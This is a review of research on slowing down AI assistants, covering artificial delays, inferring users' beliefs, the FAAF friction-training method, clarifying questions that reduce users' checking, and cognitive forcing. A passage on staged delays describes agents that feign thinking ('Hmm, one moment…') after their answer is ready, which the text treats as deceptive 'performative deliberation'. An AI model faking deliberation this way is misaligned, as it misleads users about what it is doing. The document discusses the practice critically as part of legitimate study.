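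Both effects are modest, and testing seven ratings makes it more likely that at least one difference appears by chance. A standard correction would require a p-value below about 0.007 for each rating. Thoughtfulness (p = 0.007) is borderline, and usefulness (p = 0.028) does not meet the threshold.

People sent about as many messages, and copied and pasted about as often, whether they waited 2 or 20 seconds. The type of task had a larger effect on the number of messages, which averaged 6.2 for creative tasks and 5.1 for advisory ones. The sample was large enough to detect medium-sized effects reliably, but small changes in behaviour may have gone undetected. At an average of 5.7 messages, increasing the wait from 2 to 9 seconds added only about 40 seconds to a session that typically lasted 25 minutes, which may have been too little for people to change their habits.

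Tan and colleagues also asked the 140 people who had noticed a delay how it affected them. Forty-five per cent described little or no effect, 31 per cent took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, and 14 per cent suspected a technical problem. Only five people, all in the nine-second group, described using the time productively, for example by rereading the instructions or planning their next message. This is discouraging for designers who add delays to make users reflect, though people may reflect without mentioning it.

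The exclusion rule slightly weakens the comparison. The researchers removed 63 people whose typical wait was more than 20 per cent longer than planned. This allowed up to 0.4 extra seconds in the two-second group, but up to 4 in the 20-second group. The rule may therefore have removed more people with slow connections from the two-second group, making the groups less alike.

### Why delays hurt spoken agents

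In spoken conversation, people usually answer each other in less than a second. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) found that longer waits clearly harmed people's impressions of talking agents. In virtual reality, 54 participants ran errands in a shop, a hotel and a museum, where they spoke to nine characters controlled by a language model. The characters replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. The software needed 1.5 seconds on average, and the researchers added delay to produce the two longer waits.

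They also varied what happened during the wait. The character did nothing, showed a loading symbol above its head with a processing sound, or made a thinking gesture and said something like "Hmm, let's see…" Each participant experienced all nine combinations.

When nothing filled the wait, people found the characters less engaging, less competent and more awkward to talk to if they replied after 6.5 seconds rather than 1.5, and were less willing to talk to them again. At the end, 31 of the 54 people chose a character that had replied after 1.5 seconds as their favourite, compared with the 18 expected by chance, and 33 chose one that had taken 6.5 seconds as their least favourite.

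The spoken fillers made the characters seem quicker to respond at the two longer delays, even though participants were asked how soon the characters responded "meaningfully". But the fillers did not significantly improve ratings of engagement, competence or any other impression at a given delay. The loading symbol did not significantly improve ratings on any measure. A filler may reassure people that the agent has heard them, but they still have to wait for the answer. For future systems, 35 people ranked the natural fillers first, 12 the loading symbol and seven nothing.

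Differences between the two experiments could explain why their results seem to disagree. A four-second silence is conspicuous in face-to-face conversation, whereas people expect to wait for a page of written advice. Maslych and colleagues cite earlier findings that users of text chatbots prefer a short delay to either none or a long one, and that people may interpret a silence of about five seconds as a negative answer. Their participants could also compare fast and slow characters directly. Each of Tan and colleagues' participants experienced only one speed, so those who waited nine seconds had never seen the assistant answer in two and had less reason to resent the delay.

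### What a better rating leaves open

No published experiment appears to show that a delay alone raises task success for a text-based agent. Tan and colleagues didn't grade the slogans, emails and other texts that people submitted, and Maslych and colleagues measured impressions. Making people wait before they can see or accept an AI's advice is a different intervention, because it can give them time to form their own view.

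The thoughtfulness ratings can't fill this gap. The same model wrote the replies at every speed, and the program started generating each one immediately, so a longer wait did not mean that more thought had gone into the reply. Users could still have affected the quality, for example by writing fuller messages to avoid a second wait. Twelve people said they had changed their approach, seven of them in the 20-second group, but it is unknown whether their work improved.

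A delay could even raise the rating and lower the success rate. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's hotel booking is right and *d* the chance that the user catches a wrong one in time:

final success = p + (1 − p) · d

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent is right 80 per cent of the time and users catch half of its mistakes, for a final success rate of 90 per cent. If a delay makes the agent seem more careful and users then catch only 40 per cent of its mistakes, success falls to 88 per cent. If users instead reread their request during the wait and catch 60 per cent, success rises to 92 per cent. Because a delay could have either effect, researchers would need to measure whether the finished work is correct. They could plant errors in some replies, show the same replies after 2 or 9 seconds, and count how many errors people correct.

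### The objection to pretending to think

Despite the missing evidence on success, Tan and colleagues suggest that developers of writing and research tools might slow replies on purpose. They also raise the main ethical objection, which is that people can't see how long a model needs and so may take a staged delay as proof of reasoning that never happened. The researchers cite a classification of deceptive designs that calls this "performative deliberation". They worry that novices will be more easily misled than experts, who can judge the answer itself. In medicine or finance, even a short artificial wait could do harm.

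Their trust ratings didn't rise with the delay, so the experiment doesn't show that people relied more on the slower replies. But the objection doesn't depend entirely on greater reliance. An agent that says "Hmm, one moment…" when it has already prepared its answer, as some of the virtual characters did, gives a false impression of what it is doing, even if the user isn't harmed.

Designers sometimes defend such tricks as benevolent deception, meaning deception for the user's good. Tan and colleagues recommend telling people when a delay is deliberate or letting them control it. Disclosure would probably weaken any effect that depends on users believing the machine is working. It needn't weaken a pause meant to give the user time to think, since the agent can explain the pause openly: "Before I book this, take a moment to check the dates." An agent with nine seconds to spare might use them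 better by checking the booking against the user's request.

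## Inferring what the user believes and wants

An agent that checks a booking against the user's request can still miss what the user wants, because the dialogue state records only what the user has said. To do better, it has to estimate mental states it can't observe, such as the user's goal (a room near the station), beliefs (that the price includes breakfast) and satisfaction with the conversation so far. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind.

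A user who wrongly believes that the price includes breakfast may be satisfied with a booking that doesn't meet their goal, so an agent that tracks only satisfaction has no reason to correct the mistake. The user's confidence also matters, because someone who is unsure about breakfast may ask, but someone who is certain probably won't, so the agent has to raise it. *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind* (2024) tests language models on the harder task of predicting how uncertain a speaker is.

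### How a reply changes the estimate

A question helps with these estimates because people with different goals tend to answer it differently. Suppose the agent again thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the user wants the centre of Cambridge and a 40 per cent chance that they want to be near the station. It asks, "Will you be arriving by train?" and the user says yes. Suppose also that 30 per cent of people who want the centre arrive by train, compared with 90 per cent of those who want the station. (All these numbers are invented.) Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

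P(centre | yes) = P(yes | centre) · P(centre) / [P(yes | centre) · P(centre) + P(yes | station) · P(station)]

= 0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.18 / 0.54 ≈ 0.33

The station is now the better guess, at 67 per cent. If the user had said no, the probability of the centre would have risen to 91 per cent.

An agent can also learn what a user wants by stating an assumption. Suppose it says, "I'm assuming you want to be in the centre," and the user replies, "Fine, as long as we can walk to the train." The reply makes it more likely that the user would prefer to stay near the station. The user also learns what the agent believes, which they would not learn from a question about trains.

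The accuracy of the update depends on the agent's assumptions about how people behave. If 90 per cent of people who want the centre arrive by train, the same share as those who want the station, the answer "yes" is no evidence either way, and the probability that the user wants the centre should stay at 60 per cent. An agent that uses the wrong figures will switch to the station with no less confidence than before.

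### Predicting satisfaction

İnan and colleagues also used their 1,000 MultiWOZ dialogues, each with one random turn labelled for friction, to test whether slowing moves are associated with better estimates of user satisfaction. They had GPT-4o, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and two of Mistral's Mixtral predict the user's satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5. They used a prompting method, developed earlier by two of the researchers, that asks a model to rate the strength of a person's belief on a continuous scale.

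The researchers measured error as the squared difference between the prediction and the average human rating. They averaged the errors over the five models and grouped the dialogues by friction label. Errors tended to be lower when the labelled turn contained certain kinds of friction.

İnan and colleagues checked this with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the errors from smallest to largest and tests whether the ranks differ between groups by more than chance would explain. The result was significant, so at least some of the groups probably differ. The test doesn't identify which kinds of friction have lower errors, so they judged that from a bar chart.

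They conclude that friction improves the modelling of users, perhaps because a slower conversation reveals more about goals and beliefs. But this is again only a correlation, because nobody inserted the friction. For example, some kinds of friction tended to appear in longer dialogues, which give a model more text to judge from. The labels are also a weakness, because GPT-4o both supplied them and was one of the five predictors. Plain, explicit language in a conversation might make it easier both to recognise friction and to predict satisfaction. Better labels are possible. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (2026) adapted the same five categories, and two human annotators reached a kappa of 0.72 with each other, while GPT-5.1 reached 0.64 with the humans.

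*Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Sun et al., 2021) took its satisfaction scores from 40 hired annotators who read the conversations, not from the users. The models were therefore predicting how the annotators thought a crowd worker playing a traveller would feel, based on the same text the annotators had read. If a traveller disliked the location but didn't mention it, neither the annotators nor the models could know, and a prediction that matched the annotators' rating would still count as accurate.

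Squared error can also be low for reasons unrelated to understanding. *Metaphorical User Simulators for Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) notes that most turns in these annotations are rated "fair", the middle of the scale. Suppose ratings of whole dialogues cluster in the same way, and a program always predicts 3 without reading anything. If nine in ten dialogues with probing are rated 3 and the rest 4, its average squared error on them is 0.1. If only six in ten of the other dialogues are rated 3 and the rest 4, its error there is 0.4. Probing would then seem to help a program that doesn't model anyone. A convincing test would add a slowing move to half of a set of live conversations, then ask the users what they had wanted and how satisfied they were.

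### Contradictory beliefs

In *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework* (FAAF), another project in DARPA's FACT programme, Nath, Graff and colleagues (2025) train a model to look for frictive states. In a frictive state, partners hold contradictory beliefs about something that matters to the task, with one believing a statement and another seeing evidence against it. For example, a traveller believes a hotel is a short walk from the station, but their companion has seen a map that puts it three kilometres away. A blank slot isn't a frictive state, because nobody disagrees yet. Some disagreements are harmless. If the two have hired a car, they can book the hotel without settling the distance. Nath and colleagues call a state functionally frictive if it holds up the task or creates a serious risk of failure.

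The agent responds with a friction intervention, which prompts people to re-examine their beliefs and needn't take a side. For example, it could ask, "What are you each basing the distance on?" This approach is part of a broader theory in *Frictive Policy Optimization for LLMs* (2026), which treats clarifying, verifying, challenging, redirecting and refusing as actions that an agent should choose for their effect on what people later believe.

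The training data come from two group tasks. For *DeliData*, Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos (2023) recorded 500 groups working on the Wason card task, a logic puzzle from the 1960s. Each person sees four cards, such as A, D, 4 and 7, and has to choose which to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Choosing the 4 instead of the 7 is tempting but wrong, because nothing behind the 4 could break the rule. People answer alone, discuss the puzzle in a chat, then answer again. In 64 per cent of the conversations, the group found a better solution than its members had found alone.

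In the Weights Task, groups of three use a balance scale to work out the weights of five coloured blocks. The dataset has recordings of only ten groups. People also rarely make the kind of intervention that Nath and colleagues want to teach. DeliData has about 3.5 probing remarks per conversation, and the Weights Task has about four friction interventions per group. The researchers therefore generated most of their training examples.

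### How the framework trains an agent

Formally, FAAF uses two policies with opposite aims:

J = min over π_φ, max over π_f, of E[ P(f ≻ φ | x) − β · KL(π_f ‖ π_ref | φ, x) + β · KL(π_φ ‖ π_ref | x) ]

x is the conversation so far. The first policy, π_φ, writes φ, a plain-language description of the frictive state. The second, π_f, reads the conversation and the description and writes the intervention f. P(f ≻ φ | x) is the probability that an expert would prefer intervening to leaving the disagreement alone, and E is the average over what the two policies might write. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a policy has moved from the reference model, π_ref, and β sets the weight given to that movement.

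Training adjusts π_f to maximise the total, which favours interventions that experts would prefer. The minus sign on its KL term penalises it for moving far from the reference model. Training adjusts π_φ to minimise the total, which favours disagreements that a bland remark wouldn't resolve. Its KL term has a plus sign because a larger total penalises this policy.

Nath and colleagues show that a single model can learn both parts from pairs of interventions, a better one (f_w) and a worse one (f_l), by minimising

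L = average of [1 − β(ΔR + ΔR′)]²

ΔR = log [π(f_w | φ, x) / π_ref(f_w | φ, x)] − log [π(f_l | φ, x) / π_ref(f_l | φ, x)]

ΔR measures how much training has shifted the model towards the better intervention. If training makes the better intervention 10 per cent more probable than before and the worse one 10 per cent less, ΔR is about 0.20. ΔR′ is the same quantity computed without the description φ. The loss reaches zero when ΔR and ΔR′ add up to 1/β. After training, the model receives only the conversation.

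The researchers built the pairs with GPT-4o, which read short stretches of conversation, described the frictive states, wrote possible interventions and scored them out of 10. They paired high-scoring interventions with low-scoring ones, then expanded the card-task set to 68,618 pairs by swapping letters and numbers for others of the same type, such as 8 for 4. *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy, 2025) reports that this set grew from 6,000 pairs, so the data are less varied than 68,618 separately written pairs would be. For the Weights Task, GPT-4o also invented conversations between people with different personalities, which gave 56,698 pairs. The researchers kept the real conversations for testing.

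Two people checked 50 pairs of interventions from each task, choosing the one that would better prompt the group to reflect without giving away the solution. Cohen's kappa was 0.92 for the card task and 0.58 for the Weights Task. The card pairs were probably easier to judge, because GPT-4o's average scores for the better and worse interventions were further apart (8.0 and 4.0, compared with 8.5 and 6.0 for the invented weights conversations). Nath and colleagues take these results as evidence that GPT-4o's preferences match people's, but the check covered only which of two interventions seemed more helpful. They leave it to future work to check whether the descriptions of people's beliefs are right.

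### What the judges preferred

Nath and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, with FAAF and three standard methods. DPO and IPO learn directly from the pairs, and PPO uses reinforcement learning with a second model that predicts which intervention is better. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged each trained model's interventions better than those of a model that had only learned to imitate good examples.

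| Training method | Card task (%) | Invented weights conversations (%) | Real weights conversations (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FAAF | 75.7 | 91.5 | 90.9 |
| DPO | 70.8 | 82.9 | 89.0 |
| IPO | 70.1 | 83.0 | 82.0 |
| PPO | 68.9 | 73.6 | 76.0 |

FAAF came first in all three tests, but on real weights conversations it beat DPO by only about two judgements out of roughly 100, a total inferred from the reported margins of error. On the same conversations, GPT-4o rated DPO higher for actionability, with a win rate of 92.0 per cent against FAAF's 81.8 per cent.

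A small reward model, used as a second judge, rated FAAF above each of the three rivals in 73 to 82 per cent of direct comparisons. But it was trained on the pairs that GPT-4o scored. GPT-4o also wrote and ranked the training examples and served as the other judge, so agreement between the two judges adds little independent support.

Going by the reward model's judgements, the belief descriptions seem to improve the interventions, but most of the gain over the original Llama model doesn't depend on them. Against that model, full FAAF won 86.2 per cent of comparisons on the card task, and a version trained without the descriptions won 82.2 per cent. The gap between the two versions was six points on real conversations from the weights task and nine on invented ones.

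In both tasks, everyone also sees the same cards or blocks. *From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry* (2026) extends the approach to partners who see different things, and warns that an agent can create false common ground by confirming an apparent agreement without checking it. Hotel booking has this difficulty because only the agent can see the database.

### Agreement and correctness in simulated groups

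A judge who reads one remark can't see what the group does next, so in their September 2025 follow-up, Nath and colleagues had separate copies of GPT-4o-mini play the group's members while a trained model intervened at every turn. They ran 50 ten-turn conversations on each task and used GPT-4o to extract the statements that the members agreed on, to measure common ground.

The follow-up also addresses how listeners may reinterpret an intervention. In one example, the agent suggests turning over an odd card but doesn't say to leave the even one alone. The group turns over A, 7 and 4, which is wrong because the 4 is unnecessary. Nath and colleagues prove that methods such as DPO are optimal only if nobody changes the agent's action in this way. In a second condition, they tested the problem at its worst by telling the simulated members to acknowledge each intervention but not act on it.

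The table shows results for the card task. "Shared" is the average share of 16 possible statements that the members agreed on.

| Training method | Correct (%) | Shared (%) | Correct, told to ignore (%) | Shared, told to ignore (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FAAF | 48.5 | 20.1 | 52.6 | 19.6 |
| DPO | 41.8 | 20.9 | 42.8 | 20.1 |
| PPO | 40.9 | 18.0 | 38.2 | 18.1 |
| Imitating whole conversations | 36.9 | 21.0 | 47.4 | 17.9 |
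| Imitating single interventions | 35.5 | 20.4 | 28.3 | 17.8 |
| IPO | 35.2 | 20.5 | 39.1 | 19.2 |

FAAF groups were right more often than the others, though they didn't agree on more. The same difference appeared in the normal condition of the Weights Task, where DPO groups ended with an average of 5.7 shared statements and FAAF groups with 5.1. Of the shared statements per turn, 16.6 per cent were wrong in DPO groups, compared with 7.1 per cent in FAAF groups. An agent that aims only to increase common ground could therefore lead a group to agree on more but be less accurate.

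Oddly, FAAF groups did better when their members were told to ignore the interventions. On the Weights Task, they ended with 8.3 shared statements instead of 5.1. Nath and colleagues suggest that the members kept rephrasing the agent's points and gradually settled on them. The members may also have failed to follow the instruction, or solved more of the problem by themselves. A group with no intervening agent would help separate these explanations, but every group had one. The experiment therefore compares ways of training the agent and can't show that intervening is better than leaving the group alone.

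The results are also less precise than they look. The standard error for FAAF's 48.5 per cent is 1.0 percentage point, which would require about 2,500 independent answers, but there were only 50 conversations, and answers within a conversation tend to be alike. If each conversation counted as one independent result, the standard error would be about seven points, as large as FAAF's lead over DPO.

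Simulated groups may also agree more readily than people do. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) replayed 100 DeliData groups with a DeepSeek model, giving each simulated member a real participant's first answer. Among the 45 groups in which every person had spoken, 51 per cent of the human groups reached full agreement, compared with 85 per cent of the simulated groups in chat mode and 96 per cent in reasoning mode. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers in the task with ordinary words, 74 per cent of all the reasoning-mode groups agreed on a wrong answer.

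### Tests with human groups

Nath and colleagues call FAAF's performance with real people an open question. Other researchers have put simpler agents into human groups, with mixed results.

Georgi Karadzhov, who led the work on DeliData, built a bot that asks probing questions without offering solutions. In his doctoral thesis, *DEliBots* (2023), he reports that the bot improved the decisions of human groups on a cognitive task, and warns that intervening too often or too rarely can do harm. In *Collaborative Evaluation of Deepfake Text with Deliberation-Enhancing Dialogue Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted the bot for a study in which 49 people first worked alone to find the machine-written paragraph in each of 14 articles, then repeated the task in 20 small groups, half of which had the bot.

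| Condition | Accuracy alone (%) | Accuracy in a group (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the bot | 45.8 | 54.8 |
| With the bot | 48.9 | 57.4 |

The groups with the bot scored 2.7 points higher, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.48). Their members had already been 3.0 points ahead when working alone, so the bot did not measurably increase the benefit of talking. It did make the discussions livelier, with more even participation and more varied reasoning.

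The content of the questions may explain part of the difference between studies. *DeliChess* (Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues, 2026) analysed 107 groups that solved chess puzzles without a bot. The number of probing remarks was not significantly related to a group's average improvement, although gains were more uneven within groups that probed more. Only questions about the possible moves were associated with larger gains (r = 0.24, p = 0.012). In endgame puzzles, more probing was associated with worse results. These are also correlations, and a group may ask more questions because it is stuck.

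Two larger experiments randomly assigned groups to conditions. In both, each member had some private information, and the group could find the best option only by pooling it. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay et al., 2025), 281 groups chose a city for a sporting event. Facilitation by GPT-4o led people to share more information, but neither GPT-4o nor a human facilitator had a significant effect on the decision.

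*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) found a clear benefit. In the study, 138 groups of three had to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member's information favoured a different candidate, so every group began with something close to a frictive state. After each message, GPT-5 scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member or argue for another candidate. It intervened only if the highest score was above 70 out of 100. It didn't know which candidate was best.

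With the facilitator, all three members chose the right candidate in 26 of 46 groups (56.5 per cent), compared with 15 of 46 without it (32.6 per cent, p = 0.022). The result was the same whether the facilitator wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. When it wrote to the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without it.

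Because a decision counted as correct only if it was unanimous, some of the gain may come from persuading a last doubter to join two people who were already right. Facilitated groups were much more likely to vote unanimously. The experiment also tested the three kinds of intervention together, so we can't tell which of them helped. Alsobay and colleagues had not succeeded, and Córdova and colleagues think they did because they targeted specific obstacles, such as early agreement, and adapted the timing to the conversation. But the two studies also used different models and tasks.

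The facilitator relied on signs in the conversation, such as quick agreement or a silent member, and was not instructed to write out who believed what. Giving half of the facilitated groups a version that also writes out each member's beliefs would test whether modeling those beliefs improves the groups' decisions.

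## How being asked changes the way users check the answer

A traveller who has just answered an agent's question about which area they prefer may read the resulting booking less carefully. This matters because the user is often the last person who can catch a mistake. Researchers usually judge clarifying questions by how much they improve the agent's work, but a full comparison must also include the mistakes that users stop catching.

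### An experiment with planted mistakes

Zheng and colleagues measured this effect with 180 people, who each used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or planning a night in New York. The assistant answered half of the participants immediately and asked the other half two questions about each decision before answering.

Every decision had three parts, each combining a requirement in the written brief with a preference the brief left open. For the smart lock, one part was installation. The lock had to be in place within a week, but the user could choose to fit it themselves or pay someone to do it. The assistant's question offered these two options and named a drawback of each.

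The researchers prepared all the answers in advance. For each part of a decision, they had two paragraphs for each of the two preferences, one that met the requirement and one that broke it. A program combined three paragraphs, one for each part, into an answer of about 200 words. According to the correct paragraph for users who chose to fit the lock themselves, they could finish within five days. According to the flawed one, the mounting bracket would take two weeks to arrive. Both paragraphs followed the user's preference, so the flawed one's only mistake was missing the deadline.

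Everyone received one answer that met all the requirements and two that each broke one requirement. For people who answered questions, one breach was adjacent, meaning it was in a part the assistant had asked about, and the other was non-adjacent, in the part it hadn't asked about. The late bracket is an adjacent breach if the assistant asked who would fit the lock, even though the question didn't mention the deadline.

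Users could find every broken requirement by comparing the answer with the brief, which stayed on screen beside the chat, but this was still hard. In a pilot study with 21 people, six identified a broken requirement and only one identified a factual error, so the main experiment used only broken requirements.

### Less checking and more acceptance

After reading an answer, people could accept it unchanged or mark the paragraphs they wanted to change and write a request.

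| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time reviewing an answer (seconds) | 80.7 | 55.0 |
| Answers followed by a request (%) | 54 | 40 |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged (%) | 61 | 76 |
| Flawed answers accepted unchanged (%) | 39 | 52 |
| Flawed answers for which the user named the breach (%) | 38 | 30 |
| "The assistant understood" my needs (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
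| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All these differences are statistically significant except the one for naming the breach (p = 0.14). Ratings of trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly either.

People who had answered questions accepted more flawed answers than people who had not, mainly when the flaw was in a part that the questions had touched. They accepted 60 per cent of the answers with an adjacent breach and 43 per cent of those with a non-adjacent one. They named 23 per cent of the adjacent breaches and 37 per cent of the non-adjacent ones. People who answered no questions had rates close to the non-adjacent figures, accepting 39 per cent of flawed answers and naming 38 per cent of the breaches.

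The questions also had a clear benefit, as requests for changes based on personal preference fell from 19 to 11 per cent of answers, presumably because the answers suited people better. The gap between how often people accepted correct answers and how often they accepted flawed ones hardly changed, at 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them. By this measure, people became more willing to accept answers in general, but no worse at telling good ones from bad. The measure is rough, because people who answered no questions sometimes had good reason to reject a correct answer that didn't suit them.

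### Why an answered question might reduce checking

Zheng and colleagues' main explanation is based on common ground. When someone asks a question and then acts on the answer, the other person has evidence that they were understood. A user who sees that the plan lets them fit the lock themselves may treat installation as settled, although the assistant has shown only that it understood the preference. The ratings fit this explanation, since people felt better understood and saw less need to double-check but didn't trust the assistant significantly more. This suggests that they relaxed about the particular task without forming a higher opinion of the assistant.

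The content of the answers could have had the same effect. Paragraphs about things the assistant had asked about always followed the user's choice, while the program picked the preference for the other paragraphs at random. Users may skim a paragraph that suits them but read one that doesn't more closely, and so notice the missed deadline too. The experiment can't separate this explanation from the first.

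A third possibility is that people who answered questions could read about two of the three parts faster because they had already thought about them. This may account for some of the time saved, but faster reading alone doesn't explain why they accepted more breaches in those parts. They may have looked only for the option they had chosen.

A further group could help separate these explanations. Its members would state their preferences on a form before meeting the assistant, then receive answers that followed those preferences. The answers would suit them just as well and the topics would be just as familiar, but they would have had no exchange with the assistant. If they checked as little as those who had answered questions, the conversation itself probably wouldn't be the cause.

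### How many mistakes the questions must prevent

The experiment gave both groups the same number of flawed answers. In real use, an agent that asks questions may make fewer mistakes, which could outweigh the drop in checking. Let *e* be the share of answers that contain a mistake and *a* the share of those that users accept unchanged. Users end up with fewer accepted mistakes after questions if

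e(with questions) / e(without) < a(without) / a(with questions)

With the experiment's figures, the right-hand side is 0.39 / 0.52 = 0.75, so questions have to prevent at least a quarter of all mistakes, or users will accept more mistakes than if the agent hadn't asked. If an agent makes mistakes in 20 of 100 answers without asking, users accept about eight of those 20. If it asks, it can make mistakes in at most 15 answers without users accepting more than that.

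| Where the mistake is | Accepted without questions (%) | Accepted with questions (%) | Reduction in mistakes needed to break even (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anywhere | 39 | 52 | 25 |
| In a part the agent asked about | 39 | 60 | 35 |
| In a part it didn't ask about | 39 | 43 | 9 |

These thresholds are imprecise. The first has a rough 95 per cent confidence interval of 6 to 40 per cent, even if all 180 flawed answers in each group are treated as independent.

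The long tasks in *LHAW* give some idea of how hard it is to achieve a 25 per cent reduction. When agents could ask for the missing details, their failure rate fell by about half on MCP-Atlas (from 56 to 27 per cent), by 22 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro and by 10 per cent on TheAgentCompany. If people accepted failed work at the rates that Zheng and colleagues found, only the MCP-Atlas improvement would be large enough. The comparison is loose because the *LHAW* agents did different work and their users were simulated.

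The calculation also assumes that questions prevent the kind of mistake that users overlook. In the experiment, the assistant already had the deadline, and asking who would fit the lock gave it no new information about the deadline. Questions may therefore prevent wrong guesses about preferences without reducing the number of broken requirements. If 20 in 100 answers break a requirement whether or not the assistant asks questions, users would accept about ten of these when it asks and eight when it doesn't. For a net benefit, the questions would have to prevent about three equally serious mismatches with users' preferences that users would otherwise have accepted.

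People may also check more carefully when they have something to lose, and the participants didn't have to live with the lock or pay for the hotel.

### Making people think before they accept

A clarifying question is meant to inform the agent, whereas cognitive forcing, which Ghosh and colleagues applied to AI-generated plans, is meant to make the user think.

The best-known test of cognitive forcing with AI advice is by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but it misidentified the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the pictures. In the ordinary designs, the advice appeared at once, in one case with a warning when the AI was unsure. The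 three forcing designs changed when people saw it:

- They had to click a button to see the advice.
- They made their own choice first and could then revise it.
- They waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

When the AI was wrong about the source of carbohydrates, people using the ordinary designs followed it 64 per cent of the time and found the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time. With the forcing designs, people followed it 48 per cent of the time and found the right ingredient 27 per cent of the time. People who had no AI found the right ingredient 49 per cent of the time on the same pictures, so forcing undid only part of the harm from the AI's mistakes.

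Accuracy over all the pictures was almost the same with forcing (57 per cent) as without it (56 per cent). A 19-point gain on the quarter of pictures with wrong advice should have raised the total by almost five points. People who had to think first therefore probably also rejected some correct advice.

The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so even a plain wait can help if it comes before the user sees any advice.

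This experiment only partly supports the claim researchers often cite it for, that people dislike the designs that help them most. People who trusted or liked a design more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, and they found the forcing designs more complex. But average ratings for "I would like to use this system frequently" didn't differ significantly, at 3.62 out of 5 with forcing and 3.78 without.

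The benefits also varied with "need for cognition", psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys mental effort. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, forcing raised success when the advice was wrong from 2 to 11 per cent among people high in this trait. Among people low in it, the rise from 3 to 6 per cent wasn't significant.

Later evidence is mixed. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. They list cognitive forcing among the methods that help, but cite only one study for it. Across all methods, seven studies found a positive influence, five a negative one and six no clear effect. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so the results may not carry over to professionals. They also warn that trust ratings don't show whether people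 rely on the right advice. In Zheng and colleagues' study, for example, people accepted flawed answers more often, but their trust ratings hardly changed.

Forcing can also fail where the stakes are high. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing methods didn't reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* notes that some studies found forcing made people defer to automation more. It also mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians, who may stop reading warnings if they have to dismiss them all day.

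Milder forms of cognitive forcing may work for some tasks. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies, with 264 and 210 people, in which an AI suggested shortest paths through a network or corrections to a text. Showing only part of the AI's explanation reduced reliance on incorrect suggestions.

### Six ways to slow down a chatbot

Most of these experiments used single decisions with a right answer. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that researchers have paid less attention to people who use AI interactively to produce something. Chen and Gero studied this kind of use in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026). They had 24 people write paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power. Each person wrote once with an ordinary chatbot, once alone and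 once with each of six chatbots that made them work harder.

After each paragraph, people rated their workload on a standard questionnaire, NASA-TLX, and their sense of ownership from 1 to 5. They later solved 50 arithmetic problems to clear their short-term memory, then wrote down as much of their own text as they could remember.

| Condition | Workload above ordinary chatbot | Minutes | Ownership | Text recalled (%) |
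| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary chatbot | – | 3.2 | 2.0 | 38 |
| Writing alone | 3.4 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 88 |
| Chatbot only asks questions | 5.6 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 78 |
| Text locks again after 15 seconds | 5.7 | 5.2–5.4 | 3.2 | 67 |
| Prompt needs 20 words, and the reply is half as long | 5.7 | 6.6 | 3.9 | 61 |
| User holds down four keys to see the text | 4.6 | 5.2–5.4 | 3.0 | 61 |
| One sentence per reply | 4.6 | 5.2–5.4 | 3.4 | 59 |
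| User drafts an answer before the chatbot replies | 2.1 | 5.2–5.4 | 3.0 | 45 |

All six slower chatbots increased workload, time and ownership compared with the ordinary one. Five also improved recall significantly, but the one that asked for a draft first did not.

Of the six chatbots, the one that only asked questions led to the best recall among users. It replied with prompts such as "Have you considered...?" and never supplied text. In a separate test, people tried to pick out a sentence they had written from three alternatives, one of them a paraphrase. They succeeded 63 per cent of the time after using the ordinary chatbot, 96 per cent after the one that only asked questions and 100 per cent after the one that replied in single sentences. Some people valued the questions for directing their thinking, but one participant had already chosen an argument and wanted facts to support it,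 so further questions hindered them.

The timed lockout hid each reply until the user moved a slider, then showed it for 15 seconds and blocked copying. It improved recall but didn't significantly improve recognition of exact sentences. One participant described being preoccupied with "how to deal with this sudden loss of info" when they should have been developing their ideas. Others asked for shorter replies that they could take in before the text disappeared, or gave up on the chatbot and wrote the paragraph themselves.

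Some participants also worked around the obstacles, which took extra effort but no extra thought. When the chatbot required longer prompts, one padded them with repeated letters and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies.

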